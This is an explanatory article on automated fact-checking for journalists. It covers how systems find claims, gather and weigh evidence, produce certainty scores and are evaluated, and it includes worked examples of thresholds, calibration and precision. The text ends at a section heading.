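# Automated fact-checking in journalism: what its verdicts must explain, and how people respond to them

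## What is automated fact-checking meant to do for journalists?

Automated fact-checking uses software to find factual claims, gather evidence about them and judge whether they are true. A claim is a statement, image or video that someone can check against evidence. A verdict is a person's or program's judgement of a claim, such as true, false, misleading or unverifiable. Most current systems combine web search with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Their developers want to speed up the work of fact-checkers, who check public claims professionally.

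Journalists use "fact-checking" for two jobs. In internal checking, a newsroom checks its own reporters' work before publication to remove errors and protect the publisher from legal claims. In external checking, an organisation picks a public claim from a politician, newspaper or social media user, investigates it and publishes the result. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), based on interviews with ten fact-checking professionals on five continents, treats the internal checker's tasks as mostly a subset of the external checker's. Most research on automation concerns external checking.

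Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread on purpose. Some researchers, including Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), use "misinformation" only for falsehoods spread by people who don't know they are false. Others use it for anything false or misleading, whatever the motive. The wider sense suits fact-checking better, since a fact-checker can often show that a claim is wrong without knowing what its author believed.

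### The four steps of a check

External checks tend to follow four steps: choosing a claim, finding evidence, deciding on a verdict and writing it up. The same error can recur many times. In Britain, for example, politicians and reporters often mistake the number of cases on National Health Service waiting lists for the number of patients, although one patient may be waiting for several treatments. In an account of how it selects claims, the London charity Full Fact (2025) reports seeing this confusion well over 50 times.

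Fact-checkers first have to notice a claim. At Full Fact, one person follows senior politicians through the morning's broadcast interviews, while colleagues on a rota read newspapers, websites and social media. They then weigh how prominent the speaker is, how often the claim recurs and how much harm it might do. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, assesses potential harm by asking whether the claim would leave people who believed it with a substantively false picture, whether enough people believe it for harm to follow, and whether those people have the means and motive to act. The number of believers needed varies widely, since it took only one man to carry out the attack on a Washington restaurant that grew out of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, whereas a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands.

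Software can help by monitoring far more material than staff on a rota can, picking out checkable claims, and matching them against earlier checks. Matching is most useful for errors like the waiting-list one, because a single article can answer every repetition. But an earlier verdict may no longer apply. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the example of a claim about infection rates that is wrong one week and correct the next.

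A fact-checker in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) said that the effort escalates when it comes to finding evidence. Fact-checkers look for an earlier check, gather documents and, for broader claims, phone experts, whose independence they also have to judge. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed insisted on primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the original video, rather than news reports about them. For the waiting lists, that means the health service's own figures and its definition of a case. Programs can search, transcribe recordings, translate, extract passages from long files and estimate where someone took a photograph. This is already the most common use of AI in fact-checking. In the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 77.4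 percent of organisations used AI tools for research and 55.5 percent for translation.

Fact-checkers find it harder to describe how they reach a verdict. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees spoke of instinct, and another said his whole team must agree before an article appears. Some outlets choose from a fixed set of labels. Full Fact writes a sentence or more, which suits a claim that gives the right number for the wrong thing. An automated system typically gives a label, often with a certainty score, a number that expresses its confidence in the verdict. The interviewees doubted that software could reach verdicts, but they did use tools to detect AI-generated images, audio and video, which they can no longer reliably identify by eye or ear. Fact-checkers are often uncertain about such content too. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 Full Fact articles on content that AI had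 or might have produced, and only 33 contained an unqualified statement that AI was involved.

The last step is to write the article, which sets out the claim, the verdict and the reasoning that connects them, with links to the evidence. According to *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), copy editors review the text, someone asks the person who made a false claim to correct it, and a social media team tries to get people to read the article. Language models can summarise the article, polish its prose or adapt it for another audience. This saves writing time, which matters most to fact-checkers working in a second language.

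### More claims than checkers

Cunliffe-Jones estimates that hundreds of thousands of false claims appear each day. Checking a single story takes hours, according to *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of unreliable news websites. The consultancy Digitalis reports that Reuters says its own checks take more than 24 hours on average.

The public waits even longer for a check, because its wait includes the time before anyone notices the claim. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, measured this delay for the 2022 United States midterm elections. They searched Google for checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories that had circulated on Twitter, now X, and found that fact-checkers had covered 63 of them, or 47 percent. The median check came four days after the story first appeared, and on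 average 79 percent of the posts spreading a story were already out by the time it was checked. Coverage was also uneven. Fact-checkers addressed all nine stories about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting. They counted only checks that were easy to find and came from outlets with high credibility ratings, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher. But a national election in the country with the most fact-checking organisations is about as favourable a case as one could pick.

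Hiring is unlikely to close the gap. The number of fact-checking projects has fallen from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437, in 116 countries, on June 1, 2026, according to the latest Duke Reporters' Lab census (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Warren and colleagues cite the lab's earlier count of 439 projects in 111 countries in May 2024, but the lab has since added projects it had missed to its past totals. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. The Washington Post gave up its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years.

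Most surviving fact-checking organisations are small and short of money. In the International Fact-Checking Network's February 2026 survey of 141 members, 61.7 percent had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3 percent had cut staff in 2025. Only 22.6 percent called their finances sustainable, while 67.2 percent described themselves as vulnerable and 8.8 percent as in crisis. Much of the trouble comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which pays fact-checkers to review posts but announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States. Meta provided 45.5 percent of the average organisation's revenue in 2024 and 34.3 percent in 2025. The survey probably understates the damage, because organisations that had already closed could not answer it.

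Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that claims involving confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24 percent of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier. In *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*, Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) directly link the loss of funding to the turn to AI for speed and scale.

### Four purposes, often left unstated

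Developers have had at least four uses in mind for these systems. A system can assist a professional, who remains responsible for what is published, or it can replace the professional and issue verdicts alone. A platform can use it to moderate posts by labelling or removing them. It can also inform readers directly, through an overlay on news content or a site where anyone can check a claim. The use determines who can catch a mistake before it affects the public. A fact-checker may catch an assistant's error, but automatic moderation can wrongly remove a true statement before anyone has looked at it.

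Researchers often don't make clear in their papers which of these they intend. For *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and related tasks, and marked what each system does, who would use it, how, and for what purpose. A paper could have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

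| Stated purpose | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Vague: no clear user or manner of use | 56% |
| Replace fact-checkers entirely | 22% |
| Assist journalists in checking public claims | 18% |
| Help readers judge what they read | 8% |
| Scientific curiosity, with no use intended | 8% |
| Help maintain knowledge stores such as Wikipedia | 7% |
| Assist journalists in checking articles before publication | 4% |
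| Moderate platforms automatically | 4% |

A well-known 2017 paper is typical of those that are vague about their purpose. Its author presented a collection of 12,836 short statements with truth labels as a response to fake news, but did not explain who would use a program trained on the collection or what they would do with its output.

Even when papers stated their purpose more clearly, the method often did not fit it. Among those that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81 percent relied on classifying claims into categories such as true and false, and only 31 percent included any search for evidence. Without a search step, a classifier can use only the wording of the claim and any evidence it is given, so it skips the step on which fact-checkers spend most of their effort. Several papers proposed to help fact-checkers by giving them truth scores, which fact-checkers had already said they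 did not find useful. Half of the proposals for automatic moderation involved deleting whatever the system judged false, although deletion can drive a message to other platforms and draw attention to it. Only 18 percent of the clearly stated purposes came with a citation on whether the plan would work, and none of the vague ones did. Where a system was supposed to justify its verdicts, the paper mentioned who would read the justifications in about 6 percent of cases.

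Schlichtkrull and colleagues read mainly introductions, and their sample of much-cited papers leaned towards older work. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. The share aiming at full automation had dropped from 22 to 7.8 percent, while the share aiming to assist fact-checkers had risen from 18 to 27.5 percent and the share aiming to generate justifications from 9 to 21.6 percent. Vagueness was still a problem. This time a language model sorted the papers, and it scored only about 50 and 57 out of 100 against human labels on the two categories that moved most, so the direction of the change is more believable than its exact size.

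Fact-checkers want software to support their work. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, interviewed Central European fact-checkers and argued for tools that take over repetitive tasks and leave judgements, such as whether a source is credible, to people. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the doubts about what software can do are now dated, but the preference for a supporting role remains. In the 2026 survey, 73 percent of organisations expected AI to play a supporting role in their work over the next three years, and 5.8 percent expected it to lead.

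### Why a bare verdict is not enough

Fact-checkers need to explain their verdicts as well as get them right, partly because they have no official authority. When a fact-checker contradicts a minister, the minister's supporters have no reason to take the fact-checker's word for it, but the fact-checker can show them how to check the claim themselves. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network must document and source their checks so that others can repeat the steps and reach the same result. This replicability was the most prominent theme when Warren and colleagues asked fact-checkers how they explain their work. One Polish editor told them that a tool that labelled claims true or false without explanation would amount to censorship.

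Verdicts also need explanations for a practical reason. If a sentence about waiting lists is labelled only "false", a reader cannot tell whether the figure is wrong or only the word "patients". An editor cannot tell either, and has to decide before publication whether the label is right.

Automation makes this more pressing because a system can deliver a confident verdict in seconds. If the verdict is wrong and nobody can check what it was based on, an editor may publish the mistake under the newsroom's name, or a reader may believe it. Listing sources does not remove the danger. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a program's choice of evidence steers its user towards one conclusion, and that many documents can look like broad agreement when they all come from a single origin.

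Whether people are misled depends on how they treat a system's output, which researchers describe with three terms. Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on a system. A commuter who tells a colleague that she would plan her week by a weather app trusts the app. Reliance is what a person does with the output, and researchers measure it by whether the person adopts the system's verdict. A man who calls the app useless but leaves his umbrella at home because it forecasts a dry day relies on it. Overreliance means adopting a wrong verdict, as when a driver follows her navigation device past a closure sign and into a dead end.

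People can rely on a tool they claim not to trust, as the umbrella man does with his app, so a questionnaire about trust cannot settle how often people overrely. Researchers have to watch what people do when the system is wrong. An Indian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that he had been about half sure a piece of media was AI-generated, and that a detection tool's score made him more confident. The score helped him if the tool was right but moved him towards overreliance if it was wrong, and he could not tell which from the score alone. He could avoid this risk by ignoring such tools, but he would then lose their help when they are right.

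## How does a system get from a claim to a verdict?

Suppose a politician says in an interview that seven million patients are waiting for hospital treatment in England, when the official figure is seven million cases. A current fact-checking system would first pick this sentence out of the interview. It would look for earlier checks of the same claim, turn the claim into questions, search the web for answers and discard irrelevant or unreliable documents. Then it would compare the remaining documents with the claim, combine the results into a verdict and write it up.

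Most systems handle only part of this sequence. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system designed for claims less than a day old that runs from the web search through to the verdict. It uses language models for narrow language tasks and takes its facts from the web. This matters for recent claims because a model's training data ends before the events in question.

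### Finding the claim and its earlier checks

"Seven million patients are waiting" is a checkable claim. "The wait is a disgrace" is an opinion, and "the list will be shorter by spring" is a prediction that nobody can check yet. Developers either train a program on sentences that people have sorted this way or describe the distinction in a language model's instructions.

Speech must be transcribed before a system can identify the claims in it. According to the News Machines newsletter article *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*, Full Fact's software monitored a five-hour presidential debate in Liberia as it streamed on Facebook and identified claims for local journalists in real time. Full Fact also says its tool located the section of a two-hour podcast that contained vaccine misinformation, which saved its staff a lot of time.

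Next, the system searches an archive of published fact-checks for a match. This is difficult because people repeat claims in different words. A keyword search for "seven million patients" would miss "7m people stuck in the queue for surgery".

To match claims that are worded differently, programs convert each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The program treats two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Keywords still help with names and exact figures, so some systems use both methods. *Multilingual and Crosslingual Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pezo, 2025) describes one that can also match a claim in one language to a fact-check in another. Full Fact also combines the two methods, and links names to entries in the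 open database Wikidata to identify the person or organisation a sentence is about.

Claims with similar meanings can still need different verdicts. "Seven million cases are waiting" and "seven million patients are waiting" would have nearly identical embeddings, but only one is true. A system that attached the old verdict to every close match would wrongly correct some politicians whose claims were accurate. A person or another program has to confirm that the old check answers the new claim.

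Often there is no earlier fact-check that matches a claim. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that only 6.5 percent of claims matched between Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, from 2016 to 2022. A system that searches only one organisation's archive will therefore miss much of what others have checked, and a claim made this morning may not be in any archive.

### Turning the claim into searches

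The simplest approach is to paste the claim into a search engine. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier system that did this with Google and used the first ten results as evidence. But a search for a politician's exact words tends to bring up reports of the politician saying them.

Newer systems split the claim into questions instead. In *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025) have a language model write ten yes-or-no questions, with a reason for asking each. They tell the model to assume the claim is true when writing five of them and false when writing the other five. One example is the claim that Wisconsin was the last American state to start paying federal unemployment benefits related to COVID. One question from the first set is whether Wisconsin was indeed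 the last, and one from the second is whether records show another state starting later, which would refute the claim.

If a model assumes the claim about waiting lists is true, it might generate a question about whether official statistics give a figure of seven million. They do, so a check that stopped there would pass the claim. If the model assumes the claim is false, it might generate a question about whether the figure counts something other than patients. Altoe and colleagues report that the two sets of questions covered a claim better than ten general questions did.

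Complex statements may need splitting first. In *FACT5*, Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan built a system that breaks a statement into its smallest separate claims and then writes questions about them. For example, "Waiting lists have doubled because of the strikes" contains a claim about numbers and a claim about causes, and evidence for one is little help in checking the other.

Altoe and colleagues' system sends each question to the Bing search engine and takes the text of the top ten pages, so one claim can produce up to 100 pages. It summarises each page by selecting the passages closest in meaning to the question, and a language model merges the ten summaries into a single account. In a separate call, a language model answers the question with "yes", "no" or "unverified", using only that account. If a summary omits a qualification, such as a footnote that the figures count cases, that qualification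 cannot affect any later step.

### Choosing which documents count

Search engines rank pages for general usefulness, so a fact-checking system has to select the evidence for a claim itself. *Fathom* (Bin Rashid and Hakak, 2025) selects evidence in two stages, first by keyword and then by similarity of meaning. RealTiCheck can apply two filters, one that keeps only mainstream news and one that keeps only documents relevant to the claim. In benchmark tests, the relevance filter improved its score more than the news filter did (14.7 percent compared with 5.9 percent), and both together improved it by 19.1 percent. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also reports that well-chosen evidence can help, based on a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated.

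A filter that admits only mainstream news has a drawback, however, because mainstream news is mostly a secondary source. If several newspapers have confused cases with patients, the filter will admit their articles and may exclude the health service's own page of definitions. RealTiCheck's design makes more sense for a claim that a bridge collapsed this morning, when news reports may be the only evidence.

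### Combining the evidence

Once it has its documents, the system must judge whether each one supports the claim, mostly by comparing the two texts. A language model receives the claim and a document and returns a label. It can mislabel a document, for instance by treating an article that quotes a politician's claim as confirming it.

RealTiCheck then calls a claim supported if the share of documents labelled as supporting it is above a set threshold. Arya and colleagues tried several thresholds. Suppose the search for the waiting-list claim leaves eight documents, and three support it because their writers made the same mistake as the politician. The share is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 percent. With the same documents and labels, the system would call the claim supported at a threshold of 25 percent but not at 75 percent.

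A reader who sees only the word "supported" cannot tell that just three of the eight documents backed the claim, or that someone chose a setting under which three were enough. Similarly, "unsupported" could mean either that five documents contradicted the claim or that five did not mention it.

The right threshold depends on which mistake would do more harm. Arya and colleagues suggest the strict 75 percent threshold when users most want to avoid endorsing false claims, but found that 25 percent better balanced that risk against the risk of missing true ones. The strict threshold would also mark more true claims as unsupported, and newsroom staff would have to pick them out.

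Arya and colleagues were surprised to find that majority voting, in which a claim counts as supported when more than half of the documents support it, often did worse than a threshold chosen for the purpose. One plausible reason is that a relevant document may not address the specific claim. An article about hospital waiting times, for example, may omit the disputed figure. If such omissions count as a failure to support the claim, many true claims will never reach a majority, especially when only a few outlets have reported the story.

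A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a document has a 40 percent chance of supporting a true claim and a 10 percent chance of supporting a false one. Suppose also that half of all claims are true and that each claim has eight documents, whose writers worked independently. We can then calculate the chance that at least a given number of documents support a claim using the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of getting a given number of heads in a series of weighted coin tosses.

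| Rule | Supporting documents needed | True claims called supported | False claims called supported | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% threshold | 2 of 8 | 89% | 19% | 85% |
| Majority | 5 of 8 | 17% | under 0.1% | 59% |
| 75% threshold | 6 of 8 | 5% | under 0.1% | 52% |

In this example, a majority vote almost never accepts a false claim, but it misses five out of six true ones. The best threshold depends on the assumptions. If writers often copied a false claim from one another, as with the waiting lists, a low threshold would perform much worse. A majority vote sets the threshold just above 50 percent, and there is no general reason why that should be the best place for it.

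Counting documents also gives every document the same weight. The health service's definition of a case settles the waiting-list claim by itself, but in RealTiCheck's share it would be one document in eight. Verso's *Big If True*, a set of fact-checking instructions for Anthropic's language model Claude, instead marks a claim as supported if two independent sources agree or if one definitive source settles it. This is closer to how fact-checkers work, and three newspapers that copied the figure from the same interview would not count as independent sources. The rule is also harder to automate, because the model has to judge which sources are independent and which are definitive. A user then has to check those judgements, whereas checking a share of documents only requires counting.

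Altoe and colleagues combine answers to questions instead of labels on documents. Their system uses five questions that assume the claim is true and five that assume it is false, and counts the answers of "yes", "no" and "unverified" in each set. For the waiting-list claim, the first set might produce one yes, three noes and one unverified, and the second four yeses, no noes and one unverified. A small program trained on 539 claims turns these six counts into one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "true" to "pants on fire". Because the program receives only the counts, an answer that settles the claim affects the rating no more than an answer on a side issue.

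The result also depends on which verdicts a system can give. RealTiCheck has two. The waiting-list claim gives the right number for the wrong thing, so it might well be "half true" on PolitiFact's scale and unsupported on RealTiCheck's. Chowdhury and colleagues use five grades because they think two oversimplify. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) tested language models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims under three labelling schemes, partly to find out whether a program can usefully predict such ratings.

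Some systems then write up the result. In Altoe and colleagues' design, a language model receives the claim, the questions, the merged accounts and the rating, and writes an article, which another program summarizes. Because the rating is fixed before the model starts to write, the article may not give the real reasons for it.

### Where a certainty score comes from

A certainty score often comes from the probabilities a language model calculates as it generates text. Before producing each word or part of a word, the model scores every possible next one, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the next word has to be "True" or "False", the probabilities of those two words show how strongly the model favours one verdict over the other.

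Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used these scores in a system they built for an experiment on how people use automated verdicts. They gave a mid-sized open model a claim and two documents, took its scores for "True" and "False", and measured its uncertainty by their entropy. Entropy is a quantity from information theory that is high when probability is spread evenly over the options and low when one option has nearly all of it. The formula is

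H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option, Σ means adding up over all the options, and the result is in bits. For a model that gives "True" 70 percent and "False" 30 percent,

H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

An even split gives 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for two options, and a split of 99 to 1 gives only 0.08. A split of 70 to 30 gives 0.88, so by this measure the model is close to maximally uncertain. Developers could show the user the 70 percent itself, or subtract the entropy from 1 and show 12 percent. Both numbers describe the same output, but an editor would probably react to them very differently.

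Neither number necessarily equals the chance that the verdict is right. A score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct verdicts, so that out of 100 verdicts with a score of 70 percent, about 70 are correct. If only 55 are correct, the system is overconfident. Checking calibration requires many scored verdicts on claims whose answers are independently known.

Scores can differ from the truth because the probabilities describe which word the model is likely to choose, given the documents it received. If every document repeats the mistake about patients, the model may put 99 percent on "True", which would be a reasonable reading of those documents. The score does not account for the possibility that the search missed a page that would have corrected the mistake.

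The probabilities can also be consistently too extreme or too cautious. With two options, they depend only on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 0.85 gives a split of 70 to 30, and doubling it gives about 84 to 16 with the same verdict. Developers can therefore improve calibration by multiplying the scores by whatever factor makes the probabilities best fit a set of claims with known answers. But the correction may fail on claims unlike those in the set. For example, a factor that works for old, widely covered political claims may not work for a rumour from this morning.

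Warren and colleagues chose an open model partly because it gave them access to the raw scores. If a commercial service doesn't provide these scores, developers can run the model several times and count how often the verdict repeats, or prompt the model for a certainty estimate. That estimate is also generated text, so it needs the same test against known answers before "90 percent" can be taken literally.

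### From trained classifiers to agents

Researchers have worked on automated fact-checking since the early 2010s, and ClaimBuster, an early system, divided the job into four components. For years the typical component was a classifier, a program that learns from thousands of labelled examples to sort new ones into the same categories. A classifier is fast, cheap to run and consistent. It might learn that claims about secret cures are usually false, but without a search step it could not look up how the health service counts cases.

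Language models that search can look for the answer and need no new training for each subject, but they were not immediately better at fact-checking. *Surprising Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Transformers for Fact-Checking over Larger Language Models* (2024) reported that smaller models trained for fact-checking held up surprisingly well against bigger general-purpose ones. That result may no longer hold, because the general-purpose models of early 2024 are now far out of date, but small classifiers remain useful inside larger systems. The survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) finds language models used at every stage from detecting claims to writing explanations, and also to produce training data and evaluate results.

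Many systems still follow a fixed sequence of steps. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) is slightly more flexible. It plans its searches, summarises what it finds and combines the evidence, and can then search again before giving a verdict. In the waiting-list example, the first search might find the figure of seven million, and a second could look up what that figure counts.

Agents go further by running a language model in a loop with access to tools, where each step depends on what the model has just found. An agent might open a news report, follow the link to the official statistics, download a spreadsheet, do a calculation and go back to search for a definition. Big If True works partly in this way. It uses Claude's ability to run code to check the arithmetic in a draft, so it can catch errors that a web search would not, such as a rise in revenue from $10 million to $12 million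 described as 30 percent when it is 20. Agents can also run for a long time without supervision. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving one to check 82 photos overnight.

An agent can find the spreadsheet because it chooses its own steps, but this also makes its work harder to retrace. With a fixed sequence, an editor knows there were ten questions and ten pages for each, and can look for the step that failed. An agent may take different steps each time it checks the same claim, so the editor needs a record of what it searched for, what it opened and why it stopped.

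### Where errors enter

The more steps a system has, the more chances it has to make a mistake. If a system had eight steps, each was right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake made the verdict wrong, the verdict would be right only 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). Real systems can tolerate some mistakes, since one irrelevant document among eight seldom changes the verdict. But an early mistake, such as failing to ask a relevant question, is hard to repair because later steps work only with what they receive.

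Missing evidence is the hardest problem to detect. Some evidence is not online, and some does not exist yet. Big If True has a separate verdict, "couldn't verify", for cases such as a quote only the reporter heard or a document only the reporter has. In a system with two outcomes, a true claim that nobody has reported looks the same as a claim that reporters have investigated and found baseless. This confusion is most likely in the first hours of a story, when RealTiCheck is meant to be used.

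Evidence published after a claim causes a different kind of error. If the politician's figure was correct in March and the list had grown by half a million by June, a search in June could make a correct statement look wrong. Later evidence can also make a system look better than it is. Researchers mostly test on old claims, when the web already holds the official inquiry, the apology and the correction that a journalist wouldn't have had on the day. AVeriTeC, a widely used collection of real claims already checked by fact-checkers, includes only evidence that was available at the date of the claim, according to *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024). Altoe and colleagues restrict their searches to pages published on or before that date. Even so, a page can keep its original date after an editor has updated the text.

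When a system is tested on claims that professionals have already checked, its search may return the published fact-check. A system that finds PolitiFact's article can copy the rating without weighing any evidence and still appear highly accurate. Developers then learn how well it finds existing fact-checks, but very little about how it would handle a new claim. Altoe and colleagues therefore block the websites of fact-checking organisations, although a newspaper's report of the same fact-check could still get through. In everyday use, returning the fact-check is helpful, since finding earlier checks is one of the system's jobs.

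A language model may also have learned the fact-check from its training data, which a search filter cannot change. Altoe and colleagues instructed their models to use only the text provided, but a model may not follow that instruction. They therefore also tested the system on 37 claims published after the models' training data ended, and its score came within 2 percent of its score on older political claims. All 37 claims were false, however, so a system that tended to answer "false" would also have scored well. Altoe and colleagues call the result a good indication rather than proof.

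## How often are the verdicts right?

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It means little unless you know the mix of claims tested. Altoe and colleagues' 37 recent claims, for example, were all false, so a system that called every claim false would have been 100% accurate. Researchers therefore also measure precision and recall for each kind of verdict. For the verdict "false", precision is the share of claims the system called false that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the system called false.

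A system can raise precision at the expense of recall, or recall at the expense of precision. If it calls every claim false, its recall is 100 percent but its precision is poor. If it calls a claim false only when the evidence is overwhelming, its precision will be high, but it will miss many false claims. An editor about to correct a politician in print needs precision, because a wrong verdict of "false" accuses someone who told the truth. A fact-checker looking for claims to investigate may prefer recall and accept spending time on some that turn out to be true.

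### The same system on a different mix of claims

Suppose a newsroom runs 1,000 claims through a system, and 100 of them are false. The system catches 90 percent of the false claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones. It therefore flags 90 false claims and 90 true ones, so half of its "false" verdicts are wrong. Its recall and accuracy are still both 90 percent, since it gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right. An editor who knew only that the system was 90 percent accurate would probably expect one "false" verdict in ten to be wrong.

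The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of claims that are false before anyone checks them. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of true claims that the system wrongly flags, then

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With r at 90 percent and f at 10 percent throughout, precision depends entirely on b.

| False claims among 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision of "false" |
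|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 700 | 630 | 30 | 95% |

Test sets mostly resemble the bottom row of the table, because researchers build them from published fact-checks, and fact-checkers choose claims they already suspect. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set in which the evidence refutes 71.9 percent of the claims. A newsroom that checks every checkable sentence from a morning of interviews is likely to be much nearer the top row. The same system, with the same recall, would then be wrong far more often when it labels a claim false.

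To combine precision and recall into one number, researchers use F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. In the newsroom example, precision is 0.5 and recall 0.9, which gives an F1 of 0.64 for "false", where an ordinary average would give 0.70. For "true", precision is 810 ÷ 820, or 0.99, recall is 0.9, and F1 is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts, here 0.79. It gives a rare verdict as much weight as a common one, so with two possible verdicts, a program that always printed "false" could never score above 0.5. But an editor can't tell from macro-F1 how far to believe a particular verdict, since in this example it is 0.79 even though half of the "false" verdicts are wrong.

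### RealTiCheck on old claims and new ones

RealTiCheck, the system for claims less than a day old, reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on benchmark data. Arya and colleagues report that this is better than comparable earlier systems. A benchmark lets researchers test many claims with little effort and compare systems on equal terms. But the claims in a benchmark are old, and someone has already settled them.

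Arya and colleagues therefore ran a live test as well. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims, none more than 24 hours old, on the evidence available at the time. Arya and colleagues highlight the results for the verdict "supported". When RealTiCheck required 75 percent of the documents to support a claim, its precision was 0.88, so the professionals disagreed with about 12 of every 100 of its "supported" verdicts. At the looser 25 percent threshold, its F1 was 0.83, rising to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous.

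These are good results for claims so new, and few other tests come as close to a journalist's working conditions. But the scores of 0.81 and 0.83 don't show that RealTiCheck did better on live claims than on old ones, because 0.81 averages both verdicts and 0.83 covers only one. An editor who wants to know how often "unsupported" is right needs a separate figure. The sample is also small. With 174 claims, chance alone could move a share near 85 percent by about five points in either direction. The margin for precision is wider because it uses only the claims that the system endorsed.

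The live test measures how often a system agrees with professionals, which is not quite the same as how often it is right. Where the professionals disagreed with one another, no system could have matched them all, and the disputed claims were probably harder to begin with. Even when seven careful people agree on a verdict on the first day of a story, later evidence can overturn it.

### When a verdict also needs evidence

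A system can reach the right verdict without good evidence. A series of competitions, or shared tasks, that began with AVeriTeC is designed to rule this out. Every team's system is tested on the same hidden claims, and a verdict counts only if the system also returns adequate evidence, which the organisers judge by comparing it with evidence that people collected for the same claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first round. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which moved from text to claims that combine text and images.

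| Round | Test claims | Best score | Evidence needed for a verdict to count | Limits on systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,215, text | 63% | Enough overlap in wording with the reference | Closed commercial models allowed |
| 2025 | 1,000, text | 33% | More than half of the reference facts | Open models, one graphics card, one minute per claim |
| 2026 | 352, text and images | 55% | At least 30 percent of the reference evidence | Closed commercial models allowed |

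The fall from 63 to 33 percent does not mean that systems got worse, because the test changed. The organisers adopted a new evidence measure after finding that the old one had almost no relation to people's ratings, and they restricted teams to models that a poorly funded newsroom could run itself. The rise in 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because the evidence requirement was looser and the leading teams used much stronger models.

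A system may find good evidence that differs from the reference, so 33 percent does not mean that two verdicts in three were wrong. Akhtar and colleagues asked people to rate samples of the evidence that the systems returned. The raters found almost 80 percent of it mostly or very relevant to the claim, although about 18 percent covered none of the reference evidence. They also gave their own verdicts. The systems' verdicts matched theirs in 77 percent of the cases where the raters thought the evidence refuted the claim, and in 80 percent of those where they thought it supported the claim.

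Scores look much better without the evidence requirement. Putta and colleagues report 76.4 percent accuracy on AVeriTeC for ClaimCheck, which uses a language model small enough to run on modest hardware. That is impressive for a model of its size, but a program that always answered "refuted" would score between 61 and 72 percent on AVeriTeC's development and test sets.

All the systems did badly on claims without a clear answer. AVeriTeC has two verdicts for these, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", and in 2025 no system scored above 0.1 on either. When the human raters thought the evidence was insufficient, the systems agreed only 24 percent of the time and usually called the claim refuted or supported. The 2026 scores were also close to zero, apart from the winner's 0.29 on conflicting evidence, a category with only about seven claims. Teams had little to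 gain from getting these verdicts right, because they apply to so few test claims. But they matter a great deal to journalists, who need to know when a claim can't yet be settled so they can hold it back.

In 2025, the average score was also lower on numerical claims (0.16) than on claims about events or the properties of things (0.30). A claim like the one about seven million patients is therefore among the harder ones, even though the official figure is easy to find.

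### How much a prepared collection helps

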